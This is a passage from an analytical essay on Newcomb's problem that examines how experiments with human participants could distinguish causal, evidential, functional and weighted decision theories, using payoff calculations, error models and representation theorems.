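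Explaining it requires k to be above 0.61, which means the two dollars between $1 and $3 are worth over one and a half times as much as the first and fourth dollars combined. In the extreme case, a person cares only about reaching $3, perhaps to buy lunch. Under EDT, they should one-box at any accuracy above one half. Under CDT, they are indifferent because the extra dollar never affects whether they reach $3, so they can one-box under that theory too.

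We could check this explanation by asking participants to choose, without mentioning a predictor, between a 62% chance of $3 and a lottery that pays $4 with probability 38% and $1 otherwise. An evidential reasoner would expect these same odds and payoffs from one-boxing and two-boxing, respectively, when r is 0.62. Someone who one-boxes at that accuracy because of how they value money should therefore prefer the 62% chance of $3. If they choose the other lottery, we need another explanation for their one-boxing.

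Uneven values for money can't explain why someone one-boxes against a random device if they value the fourth dollar at all, because the threshold is then always above one half. For the choice to fit either theory, they must care about something other than money. If leaving the extra dollar feels less greedy, and that feeling is worth more than a dollar to them, both theories can recommend one-boxing. At the standard sums, the feeling would have to be worth more than $1,000. If this explanation is right, the person should also leave the dollar when they can see what is in both boxes. An experimenter who appeals to "other values" without specifying them can't derive any prediction.

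### Knowing one's own inclinations

The tickle defence, which Eells extended to Newcomb's problem, gives evidential reasoners another reason to take both boxes if they know their own inclinations.

EDT can recommend taking both boxes to people who are sure enough of their own inclination, but how sure they must be depends on the sums. Suppose half of all people are inclined to one-box and half to two-box, and people follow their inclination 90% of the time. The predictor reads inclinations perfectly, so it is right 90% of the time. A participant who is 95% sure of being inclined to one-box should give the opaque box a 99% chance of being full if they one-box and a 68% chance if they two-box. If a full box holds $3 and the other box holds $1, that difference is worth about 95 cents, so an evidential reasoner narrowly prefers both boxes. At the standard sums of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the difference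 is worth over $300,000, and the participant would have to be about 99.99% sure of their inclination before EDT recommended both.

The defence could in principle explain the largest group in Greene and colleagues' second experiment, who took the thousand and would rather have learned that they took it. An evidential reasoner who fully knows their own inclination would do both. But the machine in the experiment had made 2 million predictions without an error. If it errs about once in 2 million because people occasionally go against their inclination, the defence works only if participants thought the chance of misjudging their own inclination was below about one in two billion.

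The tickle defence can also stop EDT from explaining choices it would otherwise explain. Neal cites Arif Ahmed's speculation that Shafir and Tversky's participants thought the program worked by identifying the causes of their initial inclinations. If so, EDT would have recommended both boxes, because participants would have been aware of those inclinations, and the 65% who one-boxed would have fitted neither theory. Neal agrees with the reasoning but sees little reason to think participants believed this about the program.

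He also doubts that the defence explains why nearly everyone thinks it is fine to smoke in the smoking lesion case. He suggests that people may simply be reasoning causally, and that the tickle may be a later attempt to explain their judgment without causation. To show where the defence fails, he imagines that everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts. People with the lesion differ only in that they tend to use a decision rule that tells them to smoke and tend to get cancer, though a randomized trial has shown that smoking doesn't cause it. Because everyone has the same craving, noticing it is no evidence about the lesion, and people have no such evidence until they decide.

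Ahmed and Eells both rejected cases like this one. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation, so it couldn't work through a decision rule that matters only for people who have heard of it. Neal answers that we can imagine a world where everyone has heard of it. Eells argued that a rational person's decision rule doesn't depend on whether they have the lesion. Neal replies that Eells is assuming nobody makes mistakes about decision theory, which is hard to defend after decades of disagreement about Newcomb's problem.

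Neal's reply seems right for experiments, whose participants presumably reason in different ways. If everyone believes the instructions and wants the money, a predictor has little evidence to use except how they reason. Few participants could name the rule they use, so they couldn't work out what the predictor saw from their own desires. An experiment could still test the defence. If the experimenter asks people to notice which way they are leaning before they choose, evidential reasoners should two-box more often, particularly when M is only a few times t.

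### Imagining how the predictor works

A causal reasoner's choice can also depend on how they think the predictor works. Neal argues that they should take both boxes if the predictor uses statistics about groups of people, but only one if it simulates the reasoner.

For predictions based on statistics, Neal starts from the version of the lesion case in which the lesion affects people's decision rules. He asks whether someone who noticed that rational people get cancer more often would act irrationally to avoid it. He thinks they wouldn't, and that they should smoke. An evidential reasoner might disagree. Neal asks how they would then explain why smoking seems fine in the ordinary lesion case. They could answer that people can feel a craving but not a decision rule.

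His next case, the impersonal Newcomb problem, is harder to dismiss. The predictor makes a single prediction for everybody. It puts $1,000,000 in every participant's opaque box if more than half of the population would one-box, and leaves every opaque box empty otherwise. Participants learn that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which. Suppose R is 0.8. Someone who thinks both shares are equally likely and considers themselves typical should, after one-boxing, give the following probability to a full box:

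(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Participants should assign a probability of 0.2 to finding $1 million in the opaque box if they two-box, and 0.8 if they one-box. The expected payoffs are then $201,000 for two-boxing and $800,000 for one-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. Neal hopes that readers who accept the case for two-boxing here will also accept it when the predictions are more personal. An evidential reasoner can reply that they don't know which population they are in, and that across both possible populations most one-boxers get the $1 million.

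Neal thinks near-perfect predictions, unlike less accurate ones, require a simulation of the participant's thoughts. A statistical predictor can't know everything that might sway a participant during deliberation, such as a half-remembered argument. Accurate simulation is beyond current technology and may be impossible. Neal's argument also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious, so a person in front of the boxes could be the simulated participant, whose choice determines what goes in the real participant's box.

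We can also calculate how likely a person must think it is that they are the simulation for this explanation to work. Let s be that probability, and suppose they care about the real participant's winnings. One-boxing gains M for the real participant if the chooser is simulated and loses t if the chooser is real. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when sM > (1 − s)t, or s > t/(M + t). The threshold is about 0.001 at the standard sums and 0.25 with $3 and $1. If the predictor runs at most one simulation, s is half the probability that it runs one. A participant in Naito and Shirado's study, which used the smaller sums, would therefore have to be at least 50% confident that the AI was running a conscious copy of them, which we can safely rule out for nearly everyone. At the standard sums the required confidence is only about 0.2%, which is harder to rule out for someone who imagines a machine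 with a perfect record.

Neal recognizes that some people will say a simulated chooser breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. If we allow the case, a causal reasoner has good reason to treat a nearly perfect predictor differently from a fairly good one. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think the predictor's infallibility matters, and that people think so because of a well-documented cognitive illusion. The two positions are compatible if high accuracy matters only because of what it suggests about how the predictor works. Nozick thought accuracy mattered a great deal and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal expected that many people would still take one. Naito and Shirado's participants put the AI's accuracy only slightly above 60% on average, and their choices seem to support Neal's expectation.

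An experimenter could test the simulation explanation by giving two groups the same predictor accuracy and stakes, but telling one group that the predictor uses population statistics and the other that it runs a detailed simulation. Causal reasoners who accept Neal's argument should one-box more often in the second group, while evidential reasoners should choose the same way in both. Neal also shows that a participant may do best by choosing at random when the predictor relies on several somewhat unreliable simulations. People typically have no reason to choose at random in the standard problem, so a participant's request for a coin to flip would be unusually specific evidence for the simulation explanation.

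### Explaining a choice afterwards

An analyst can make either choice fit either theory by picking suitable beliefs after seeing the choice. One-boxing fits CDT if q is above t/M and EDT if r is high enough. Two-boxing fits CDT if q is zero and EDT if r is low enough. If nobody has measured q or r, we learn almost nothing about a person by finding that their single choice is consistent with a theory.

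The analyst could also combine explanations. Someone who one-boxes with $3 and $1, and then two-boxes at the standard sums, might have trusted the first predictor and doubted the second. Each belief is possible, but the theory didn't predict either, and the reverse choices would have been just as easy to explain.

The explanations are more useful when an experimenter can test them separately from the choice. Beliefs about influence, doubts about the predictor, curved utility, self-knowledge and suspicions of being simulated all affect what people say or do elsewhere, so an experimenter can make a prediction in advance and find out if it was wrong. Unspecified "other values" can't be tested this way. Neither can an explanation that relabels quasi-causes as causes, because CDT then makes the same predictions as EDT.

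A belief in influence is hard to check at the standard sums because the required probability is smaller than most people can reliably report. At $3 and $1, a survey could plausibly distinguish people who give influence a probability of a third from those who give it a probability of zero. The lower stakes therefore test causal decision theory better, even though participants have less reason to think carefully about a dollar.

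## Does a third theory, a mixture or random error describe the choices better?

Unusual beliefs and values can make some puzzling choices fit causal or evidential decision theory, but other choices would require beliefs that few people hold. The alternative is a different model, in which people might follow some other rule, give weight to both causal and evidential considerations, differ in the rule they follow, or follow a rule but sometimes make mistakes.

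### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. Like CDT and EDT, FDT maximizes expected utility. The three theories differ in what the agent supposes when evaluating an act a:

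EDT: E(u | act = a)

CDT: E(u | do(act = a))

FDT: E(u | do(output of the agent's decision procedure = a))

Here E(u | …) is the expected value of the outcome under that supposition. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable and updates only the variables it affects. A causal reasoner sets the physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged, while a functional reasoner sets the output of the procedure, which also changes the prediction of anyone who has accurately modelled that procedure.

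Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If both calculators are pink, their colors match only by coincidence. A predictor who models a person is like another calculator doing the same sum. The link between smoking and cancer in the lesion case is more like the matching colors, because the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision.

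FDT therefore recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as under EDT. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't consistently one-box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal reasoner would sign a binding promise to one-box before the prediction, but not one to give up smoking. Only the first promise would improve the reasoner's prospects, so the two problems must differ in some way that matters.

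| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, accurate predictor | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Both boxes transparent and full | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Prediction by a random device | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes |
| Smoking lesion, without the tickle defence | smoke | abstain | smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | confess | stay silent | stay silent |

The case with two transparent boxes separates FDT from both CDT and EDT. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects the person to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. People who would take both boxes therefore rarely see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert and meets a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The driver will help only someone who will really pay $1,000 after reaching the city. Followers of FDT would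 pay, but followers of CDT and EDT wouldn't, so the driver leaves them behind.

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both transparent boxes. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the two problems are equivalent, and people's intuitions may differ because dying in a desert is vivid or because not paying feels like betraying a rescuer. If so, these people don't follow FDT either, unless they highly value keeping a promise.

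Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, gives another reason for one-boxing in both versions. He compares decision theory to a drug trial, in which the researcher must choose what to vary. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, but if we vary the theory a person follows and let the predictor respond, followers of one-boxing theories end up richer. Greene lists theories by Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham that share this focus on success.

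FDT's supporters mostly defend it as an account of rationality, but some of their claims could also apply to how people reason. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claims that an earlier version of FDT reaches its verdicts "for reasons similar to human intuition". In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulates a population in which followers of the three theories compete, and argues for extending FDT to human problems. If people do reason this way, success in such a competition might explain why, but it isn't evidence that they do.

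The choices that fit neither CDT nor EDT don't give FDT much support. FDT gives no reason to one-box against a random wheel, since the wheel doesn't model anyone. It also can't explain one-boxing with $3 in the opaque box, $1 in the other and a believed accuracy of 62%. Even if the whole correlation between choice and prediction counts under FDT, as it does under EDT, two-boxing has the higher expected payoff. Less of the correlation may count under FDT if participants think the AI guesses from their age and education.

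That last judgment is difficult because nobody has a general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. An experimenter can therefore use FDT to predict a participant's choice only after specifying how far the predictor's forecast depends on the participant's reasoning.

### A causal argument for one-boxing

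Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, also recommends one-boxing and smoking, but claims to stay within causal decision theory. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. His argument depends on separating the decision, a state of mind that includes an intention, from the act that follows it.

In Eells's version of the tickle defence, some unknown factor causes both the person's decision and the prediction. Spohn suggests instead that the decision causes both the act and the prediction. On his view, deciding to one-box causes the million to be in the box through ordinary causation, without influencing the past.

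Spohn illustrates this with Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money doesn't depend on drinking. Someone who will reconsider in the morning has no reason to drink then, so they can't honestly form the intention. Spohn's answer is to decide firmly before midnight, collect the money and drink without reconsidering.

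Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn's account, since people seem to decide only after the predictor has finished. Spohn replies that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along without thinking about it, just as they believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. A reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also arrives at one-boxing, using causal models that include non-causal knowledge.

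People who have just met the problem in an online survey probably don't have a lifelong commitment to one-boxing. Participants in Naito and Shirado's experiments could more plausibly have decided early, because they already knew the rules when a robot or chatbot seemed to study them. Even so, Spohn's argument only makes a belief in influence more reasonable. With $3 and $1 at stake, that influence would still have to exceed 33 percentage points to justify one-boxing.

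### Death in Damascus

Some causal decision theorists keep the theory's rule for evaluating acts but require agents to update their beliefs as they deliberate. Their standard example is Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, quoted in Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019). Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written one of the two cities in his appointment book, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be, and the man dies if he is in that city.

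Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives survival a value of 10 and fleeing a cost of 1.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If p is the probability that Death will be in Aleppo, then:

U(staying) = 10p

U(fleeing) = 9(1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p

Staying is better when p is above 0.45. If the prediction is 99% reliable, p falls to 0.01 when the man becomes sure that he will stay, so fleeing looks better, and rises to 0.99 when he becomes sure that he will flee, so staying looks better. Neither act is ratifiable, because a ratifiable act still looks best once the agent is confident of choosing it. Under EDT, by contrast, staying has a value of 0.1 and fleeing −0.9, so the man stays.

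If the man's confidence shifts gradually towards whichever act looks better, it settles where the two acts look equally good. He then gives fleeing a probability f such that 0.01 + 0.98f = 0.45, which makes f about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, but that doesn't follow from these payoffs.) In James Joyce's version of the theory, the man can use a chance device to flee with probability f, while in Armendt's version he faces a tie that he has to break somehow.

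Schwarz objects that this leaves the theory with no link to behavior when no option is ratifiable. He wants decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent. He imagines a case in which Death correctly predicts which city a man will choose only 60% of the time, but Death's sister strikes down anyone who remains unsure. It seems the man should then pick a city, though neither choice is ratifiable.

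An experiment with Death in Damascus would therefore test EDT more severely than deliberational CDT. If half the participants fled, an evidential theorist would have to explain why so many paid to travel, while a causal theorist could say that they broke a tie. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that unstable problems like this one refute both theories and are a reason to adopt FDT.

Deliberation doesn't help explain one-boxing, however, because two-boxing stays better by t throughout. Only two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey proposed that evidential reasoners should choose the act they expect to rate highest in news value after deciding, which leads them to two-box as well. Khan examines a related proposal by Simon Huttegger, in which evidential reasoners learn about their own beliefs and desires as they deliberate. They always end up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, however the learning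 proceeds, but in Death in Damascus the result can depend on the details of the learning. If participants reasoned in any of these ways, we should see less one-boxing, and instability wouldn't explain why a new wording changes people's choices.

### Giving weight to both theories

Nozick returned to Newcomb's problem in 1974 and again in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). In the 1993 book he proposed that people should maximize what he called decision value, a weighted sum of an act's causal and evidential expected utilities and its symbolic utility, the value of what the act stands for. Leave symbolic utility aside for now and let the other two weights sum to one. If w is the weight on evidential utility, then:

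DV(A) = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A)

For EDT, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by (2r − 1)M − t. For CDT, the difference is −t. The difference in decision value is therefore:

w[(2r − 1)M − t] − (1 − w)t = w(2r − 1)M − t

Nozick's agent one-boxes when w(2r − 1)M is greater than t.

Suppose w is 0.1, the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the prize M in the opaque box is $1 million. Then w(2r − 1)M is $80,000, so the agent one-boxes when the transparent box holds $1,000 and two-boxes when it holds $100,000. CDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. EDT recommends one-boxing in both, because (2r − 1)M is $800,000. The pair of choices fits neither theory, but it follows from a single rule with a fixed weight.

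The LessWrong commenter who switched to two boxes when the opaque box might hold only $1,500 also fits this rule. If the predictor is right 999 times in 1,000, any w between about 0.001 and 0.67 gives the commenter's first two answers.

The weighted theory makes one-boxing at $3 and $1 harder to explain. At an accuracy of 62%, (2r − 1)M is $0.72, which is less than the sure dollar. A weight w below one reduces it further, and the agent would one-box only if w were about 1.4 or more.

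Symbolic utility could make up the difference. If refusing the dollar stands for not being greedy, and this is worth s dollars to the person after weighting, they one-box when w(2r − 1)M + s exceeds t. If w is 0.5, s must exceed $0.64. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) compares symbolic utility with what Frank Ramsey called ethically non-neutral propositions, whose truth matters to a person in itself. But unless the experimenter measures s separately, s is another unspecified "other value".

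### Uncertainty about which theory is right

A person can arrive at the same formula without believing that both kinds of utility matter, if they are unsure which decision theory is right. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that people should take this uncertainty into account when they choose, and argues that this makes sense of intuitions that seem to conflict. Many people would smoke in the lesion case, as CDT recommends, but would not press a button that kills all psychopaths if they thought only a psychopath would press it. CDT can recommend pressing the button to someone confident that they aren't a psychopath.

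In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that people should hedge by doing what is best under the theory with much more at stake, provided their credences in the two theories are not very different. Suppose someone has credence c in EDT and 1 − c in CDT, and counts a dollar as worth the same under both. The average advantage of one-boxing is then c(2r − 1)M − t. This is Nozick's formula with c in place of w, although w measures how much evidential value matters, not how likely EDT is to be correct.

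With the standard sums and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, a person who averages like this should one-box if c is above about 0.1%. Few philosophers who merely lean towards two-boxing can be more than 99.9% sure of CDT. Presumably, then, most of them either don't hedge this way or told the survey which act they consider rational, not what they would do. With sums of $3 and $1 and 62% accuracy, two-boxing is better under both theories, so hedging never favors one-boxing.

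MacAskill and colleagues argue that correlated decision-makers raise the stakes under EDT for people who care about others. Altruistic participants who thought other participants would choose as they did could therefore count the others' winnings as well as their own. This might explain some one-boxing for a dollar, but nobody has asked participants whether they thought about each other.

### One condition for several theories

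All of these rules recommend one-boxing when kM is greater than t. They differ only in what k stands for.

| Rule | k | What would have to be measured |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 2r − 1 | Believed accuracy for each choice |
| CDT with believed influence | q | Probability that the choice determines the contents |
| Weighted theory | w(2r − 1) | Believed accuracy, with at least two predictors |
| Hedging between CDT and EDT | c(2r − 1) | Believed accuracy and credence in EDT |

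The table assumes that each dollar is worth as much as the last and that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. If the two accuracies differ, r₁ + r₂ − 1 replaces 2r − 1. FDT fits the same pattern, where k is the change in the probability of a full box when the person imagines their decision procedure giving a different output.

An experimenter can find the point at which a person switches from one box to two by varying t while keeping M and the predictor the same. At that point, t/M equals k. For the agent with a weight of 0.1, k is 0.08. It is also 0.08 for an evidential reasoner who thinks the predictor is right 54% of the time, and for a causal reasoner who thinks there is an 8% chance that the choice influences the box. All three will make the same choice at every combination of M and t, so the experimenter can't tell them apart from any number of choices with this predictor.

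Measuring people's beliefs might help answer this. If someone thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice they make, and is certain that their choice doesn't influence the prediction, neither EDT nor CDT explains a k of 0.08. The weighted theory does, but only because we can set w to whatever value fits. Testing it requires a second predictor. If w is really 0.1, someone who believes that the second predictor is right 70% of the time should have a k of 0.04 and switch at $40,000. A different switching point would mean that w isn't a fixed feature of the person.

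The condition also implies that a person with a fixed k won't leave $1 behind and then take both boxes when the sure sum is only 50 cents. Someone who does this has changed their beliefs, cares about something besides the money, or has made a mistake.

### Different people or changeable people

If 43% of a group one-boxes, it may be that 43% of its members always one-box and the rest always two-box, or that each person one-boxes 43% of the time. When everyone chooses only once, both possibilities produce the same data. Naito and Shirado's mixture of causal and evidential reasoning can therefore be read either way.

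A second choice by the same people would help.

| | One-box twice | Switch | Two-box twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consistent types | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Everyone mixes at the same rate | 18% | 49% | 32% |

Real groups would probably fall somewhere in between. For a fair test, participants shouldn't learn what they won until they have finished, because the results might lead them to switch. The experimenter should also put other tasks between the choices, since people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. Twenty choices per person could then show which individuals follow a fixed rule and which choose at random. Someone with a fixed rule and stable beliefs would choose the same way every time, while someone with a 43% chance of one-boxing each time would usually do so between four and thirteen times.

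A mixture of consistent causal and evidential reasoners can explain why people choose differently only when the two theories recommend different choices. With prizes of $3 and $1 and a shared belief that the AI is right 62% of the time, both types take two boxes, so no mixture of them produces any one-boxing. The same is true of the random wheel. The people who took one box in these cases must hold different beliefs, want something else or make errors.

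### Errors that depend on the stakes

Economists often assume that people make more errors when the options are close in value. A logit model builds this in with σ, the logistic function that Naito and Shirado used:

P(one-boxing) = σ(τΔ)

Here Δ is the advantage of one-boxing in dollars according to the person's theory, and τ is again how strongly the person responds to that advantage. When τ is zero, the person chooses at random.

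The random groups in Naito and Shirado's second study let us estimate τ. One-boxing cost a dollar under either theory and 15.3% of people did it, which implies a τ of about 1.71 per dollar. If people who faced the AI made errors at the same rate and put its accuracy at 62%, the model gives these predictions:

| Rule | Δ | Predicted one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$1.00 | 15% |
| Weighted theory with w = 0.5 | −$0.64 | 25% |
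| EDT | −$0.28 | 38% |

The observed rates were 42% and 45%. Causal reasoning with errors fits them poorly, as it did in Naito and Shirado's own comparison of models. Evidential reasoning with errors comes fairly close. According to EDT, two-boxing against the AI was better by only 28 cents, so we should expect many people to make the wrong choice.

The model seems to fit individuals less well than the group. On the same curve, someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 50% one-boxes 15% of the time, and someone who puts it at 75% does so 70% of the time. One-boxers should therefore have given clearly higher estimates of accuracy than two-boxers, but Naito and Shirado found no significant difference. The model could still be right if people's answers on the slider were poor measures of what they believed. Otherwise, it roughly matches the group's rate but is wrong about how people's beliefs affected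 their choices.

Raising the stakes would test the model. With a sure sum of $5 and a random device making the prediction, a τ of 1.71 implies that about one person in 5,000 would one-box. But if people one-box because they click carelessly, the rate might stay near 15%.

Other results count against this kind of error. Shafir and Tversky's participants gave up 5 points by cooperating with a known defector and at least 10 by cooperating with a known cooperator. If cooperation were an error by people who wanted only points, it should have been more common with the defector, where it lost them fewer points. Instead, they cooperated with 3% of known defectors and 16% of known cooperators.

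A single theory with logit errors also can't produce opposite majorities at the same Δ. More than half of people one-box when Δ is positive, and fewer than half do when it is negative. Greene and colleagues found opposite majorities in two experiments with the same payoffs, so if participants in both had the same beliefs, neither CDT nor EDT with logit errors fits both results. A mixed population could fit them if the second sample contained far fewer evidential reasoners, which is possible because recruitment and exclusions differed.

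Even a mix of theories with random errors has trouble explaining people who took the thousand and would also rather have learned that they took it. Followers of CDT, EDT, FDT and the weighted theory should all hope to learn that they refused it, if they trust the machine. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would rather learn that they took it. To count the two-boxers as causal reasoners who made mistakes, we would have to assume that they answered this question wrongly more than nine times in ten, but a logit model never makes the worse answer more likely than the better one.

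## Which choices could show that an agent follows neither theory?

Suitable beliefs and values can explain almost any single choice, so a test of the two theories needs choices that cannot be explained this way. To find them, we need to know how much preferences can reveal about beliefs and values, which is the subject of representation theorems.

### What a representation theorem needs

A representation theorem derives numbers from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, we can put Amsterdam at 0, Cardiff at 1 and Bangkok at 0.75. This works only if their preferences obey certain axioms. They must be able to compare any two options (completeness),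 and if they like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, they must like C at least as much as A (transitivity).

The lottery's chances are given in that example, but Savage's theorem also derives a person's beliefs from their preferences. Someone who would rather win $10 if the box is full than if it is empty presumably thinks it is more likely to be full. With enough preferences like this, the theorem yields a single probability for each state of the world and a scale of values for the consequences.

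In Savage's framework, states must be independent of acts. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT differ over the kind of independence required. CDT requires only causal independence, while EDT requires probabilistic independence, and the same difference applies to Savage's sure-thing principle. In Newcomb's problem, the states "full" and "empty" favor two-boxing. If the states are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", the first has probability r for either act, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff with the standard sums. Savage's framework can therefore describe a one-boxer or a two-boxer, depending on the states we choose.

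It also requires people to rank acts that nobody could perform, as a comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out. One such act would pay a million dollars exactly when the opaque box is empty.

Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, does not separate acts from states. People rank propositions, such as "I take one box and it is full", and an act is a proposition they can make true. This leaves beliefs less tightly fixed, because the preferences do not determine a single probability function, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) observe in *Notes to Decision Theory*.

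We could not work out how accurate someone thinks the AI is even from a complete ranking of their preferences. With Naito and Shirado's sums of $3 and $1, for example, an evidential reasoner might value every dollar equally, think they are as likely to one-box as to two-box, and expect the AI to be right 62% of the time. Someone else could have exactly the same preferences but think the box is 80% likely to be full if they one-box and 55% likely if they two-box, provided they also valued the payoffs differently. On a scale where each person's overall prospects are worth zero, $0, $1, $3 and $4 are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2 to the first person and about −4, −1.3, 0.8 and 1.3 to the second.

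Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, considered the lack of an adequate representation theorem CDT's main foundational weakness. His own theorem is about probability and preference under a supposition. We can suppose something in two ways, which the textbook chapter illustrates with Nazi Germany having nuclear weapons in 1944. If Germany did have them, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, since we know he didn't. If Germany had had them, he probably would have used them. Evidential reasoners suppose an act in the first way and causal reasoners in the second.

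Joyce's theorem can serve as a foundation for both theories, so someone who obeys its axioms could be following either one, and breaking them is evidence that a person follows neither. They include axioms about which of two things a person thinks more likely, which make the person's probabilities unique.

All of these theorems need preferences with what *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls a "sufficiently rich and coherent structure". No Newcomb experiment has collected preferences with anything close to that structure. Most participants chose once between two options, so they couldn't violate transitivity, which takes at least three options.

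### Axioms for magical thinking

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, prove a representation theorem for a narrower set of choices, those in prisoner's dilemmas. They treat players as if each expects their own choice to make the opponent more likely to choose the same way.

Put the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. Let x be the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and y the loss from cooperating with a defector. The player thinks that the opponent will match their choice with probability α, and will otherwise defect with probability d, whatever the player does. Then:

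V(cooperating) = α + (1 − α)[(1 − d) − dy]

V(defecting) = (1 − α)(1 − d)(1 + x)

If x and y are equal, d does not affect the choice, and the player cooperates when α is above x/(1 + x). That threshold is 0.2 when x and y are both 0.25, and 0.5 when they are both 1. An experimenter can find α by raising x and y together until the player switches to defecting.

The theorem has five axioms. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, must not change a player's choice. Preferences must not jump when the payoffs change gradually. A player who defects must not switch to cooperating when x or y rises, and one who defects in two games must also defect in any game between them. Finally, players who are quicker to defect must also be more sensitive to x, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Play obeys all five axioms exactly when the model describes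 it, with a mild restriction on how players think α varies in the population.

The third axiom has good support. Charness and colleagues, whom Daley and Sadowski cite, found that cooperation fell from 60% to 23% as x rose from 0.25 to 4 and y rose from 0.25 to 1. The fifth axiom is new, and nobody had tested it directly when Daley and Sadowski wrote.

Cooperating in Shafir and Tversky's dilemma doesn't require much magical thinking. If the reward for mutual cooperation was 75 points, x is about 0.22 and y about 0.11, so a player with an α of 0.19 should cooperate whatever they expect an uninfluenced opponent to do.

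Daley and Sadowski consider magical thinking an error, but they note that an evidential reasoner would make the same choices in these games. Even if we knew a player's choices in every possible prisoner's dilemma, we couldn't tell whether they were a magical thinker or an evidential reasoner. The order of moves might help distinguish them. Morris and colleagues (1998) found more cooperation among players who moved first than among those who moved second, although the second players didn't learn what the first had done. An evidential reasoner has no reason to care about the order, but it would matter to someone who feels they can influence only choices that haven't been made yet.

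If the feeling works that way, it should not produce much one-boxing. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has already made its prediction, so a magical thinker of this kind would take both boxes.

### Tests that leave beliefs and values open

The best tests combine several choices by one person, so that any values we use to explain one choice must also explain the others.

In one such test, an experimenter rolls a die and puts $3 in an opaque box if the number is even. The other box contains $1. Suppose a person takes both boxes when they can see the $3 and when they can see that the opaque box is empty, but takes only the opaque box when it is closed. The first two choices show that they want the extra dollar whether or not the opaque box is full, so the third can't be explained by an aversion to greed, a taste for risk, or any estimate of how likely the box is to be full. CDT could explain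 the third choice only if the person thought they could influence the die, and EDT only if they thought their choice was evidence about how it landed. Taking only the closed box, as 15% to 26% of people in Naito and Shirado's random groups did, is weaker evidence without the other two choices, because those people may not have wanted the dollar.

In another test, the sums stay the same and the accuracy changes. For an evidential reasoner with any utility function u, the advantage of one-boxing is:

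r[u(M) − u(t)] − (1 − r)[u(M + t) − u(0)]

For anyone who prefers more money, the evidential advantage of one-boxing rises with the predictor's accuracy, r, as long as the opaque box's possible prize, M, is greater than the sure amount, t. An evidential reasoner who one-boxes at 60% accuracy must therefore also one-box at 90%. A causal reasoner who wants the extra dollar and believes the choice has no influence on the prediction two-boxes at both. Someone who one-boxes at 60% and two-boxes at 90% fits neither theory, and giving each theory a fixed weight can't explain the pattern either. Doubt about the stated accuracy could still explain it, but only if the person found the 90% claim less than a quarter as credible as the 60% claim, assuming that the predictor is just guessing if the claim is false.

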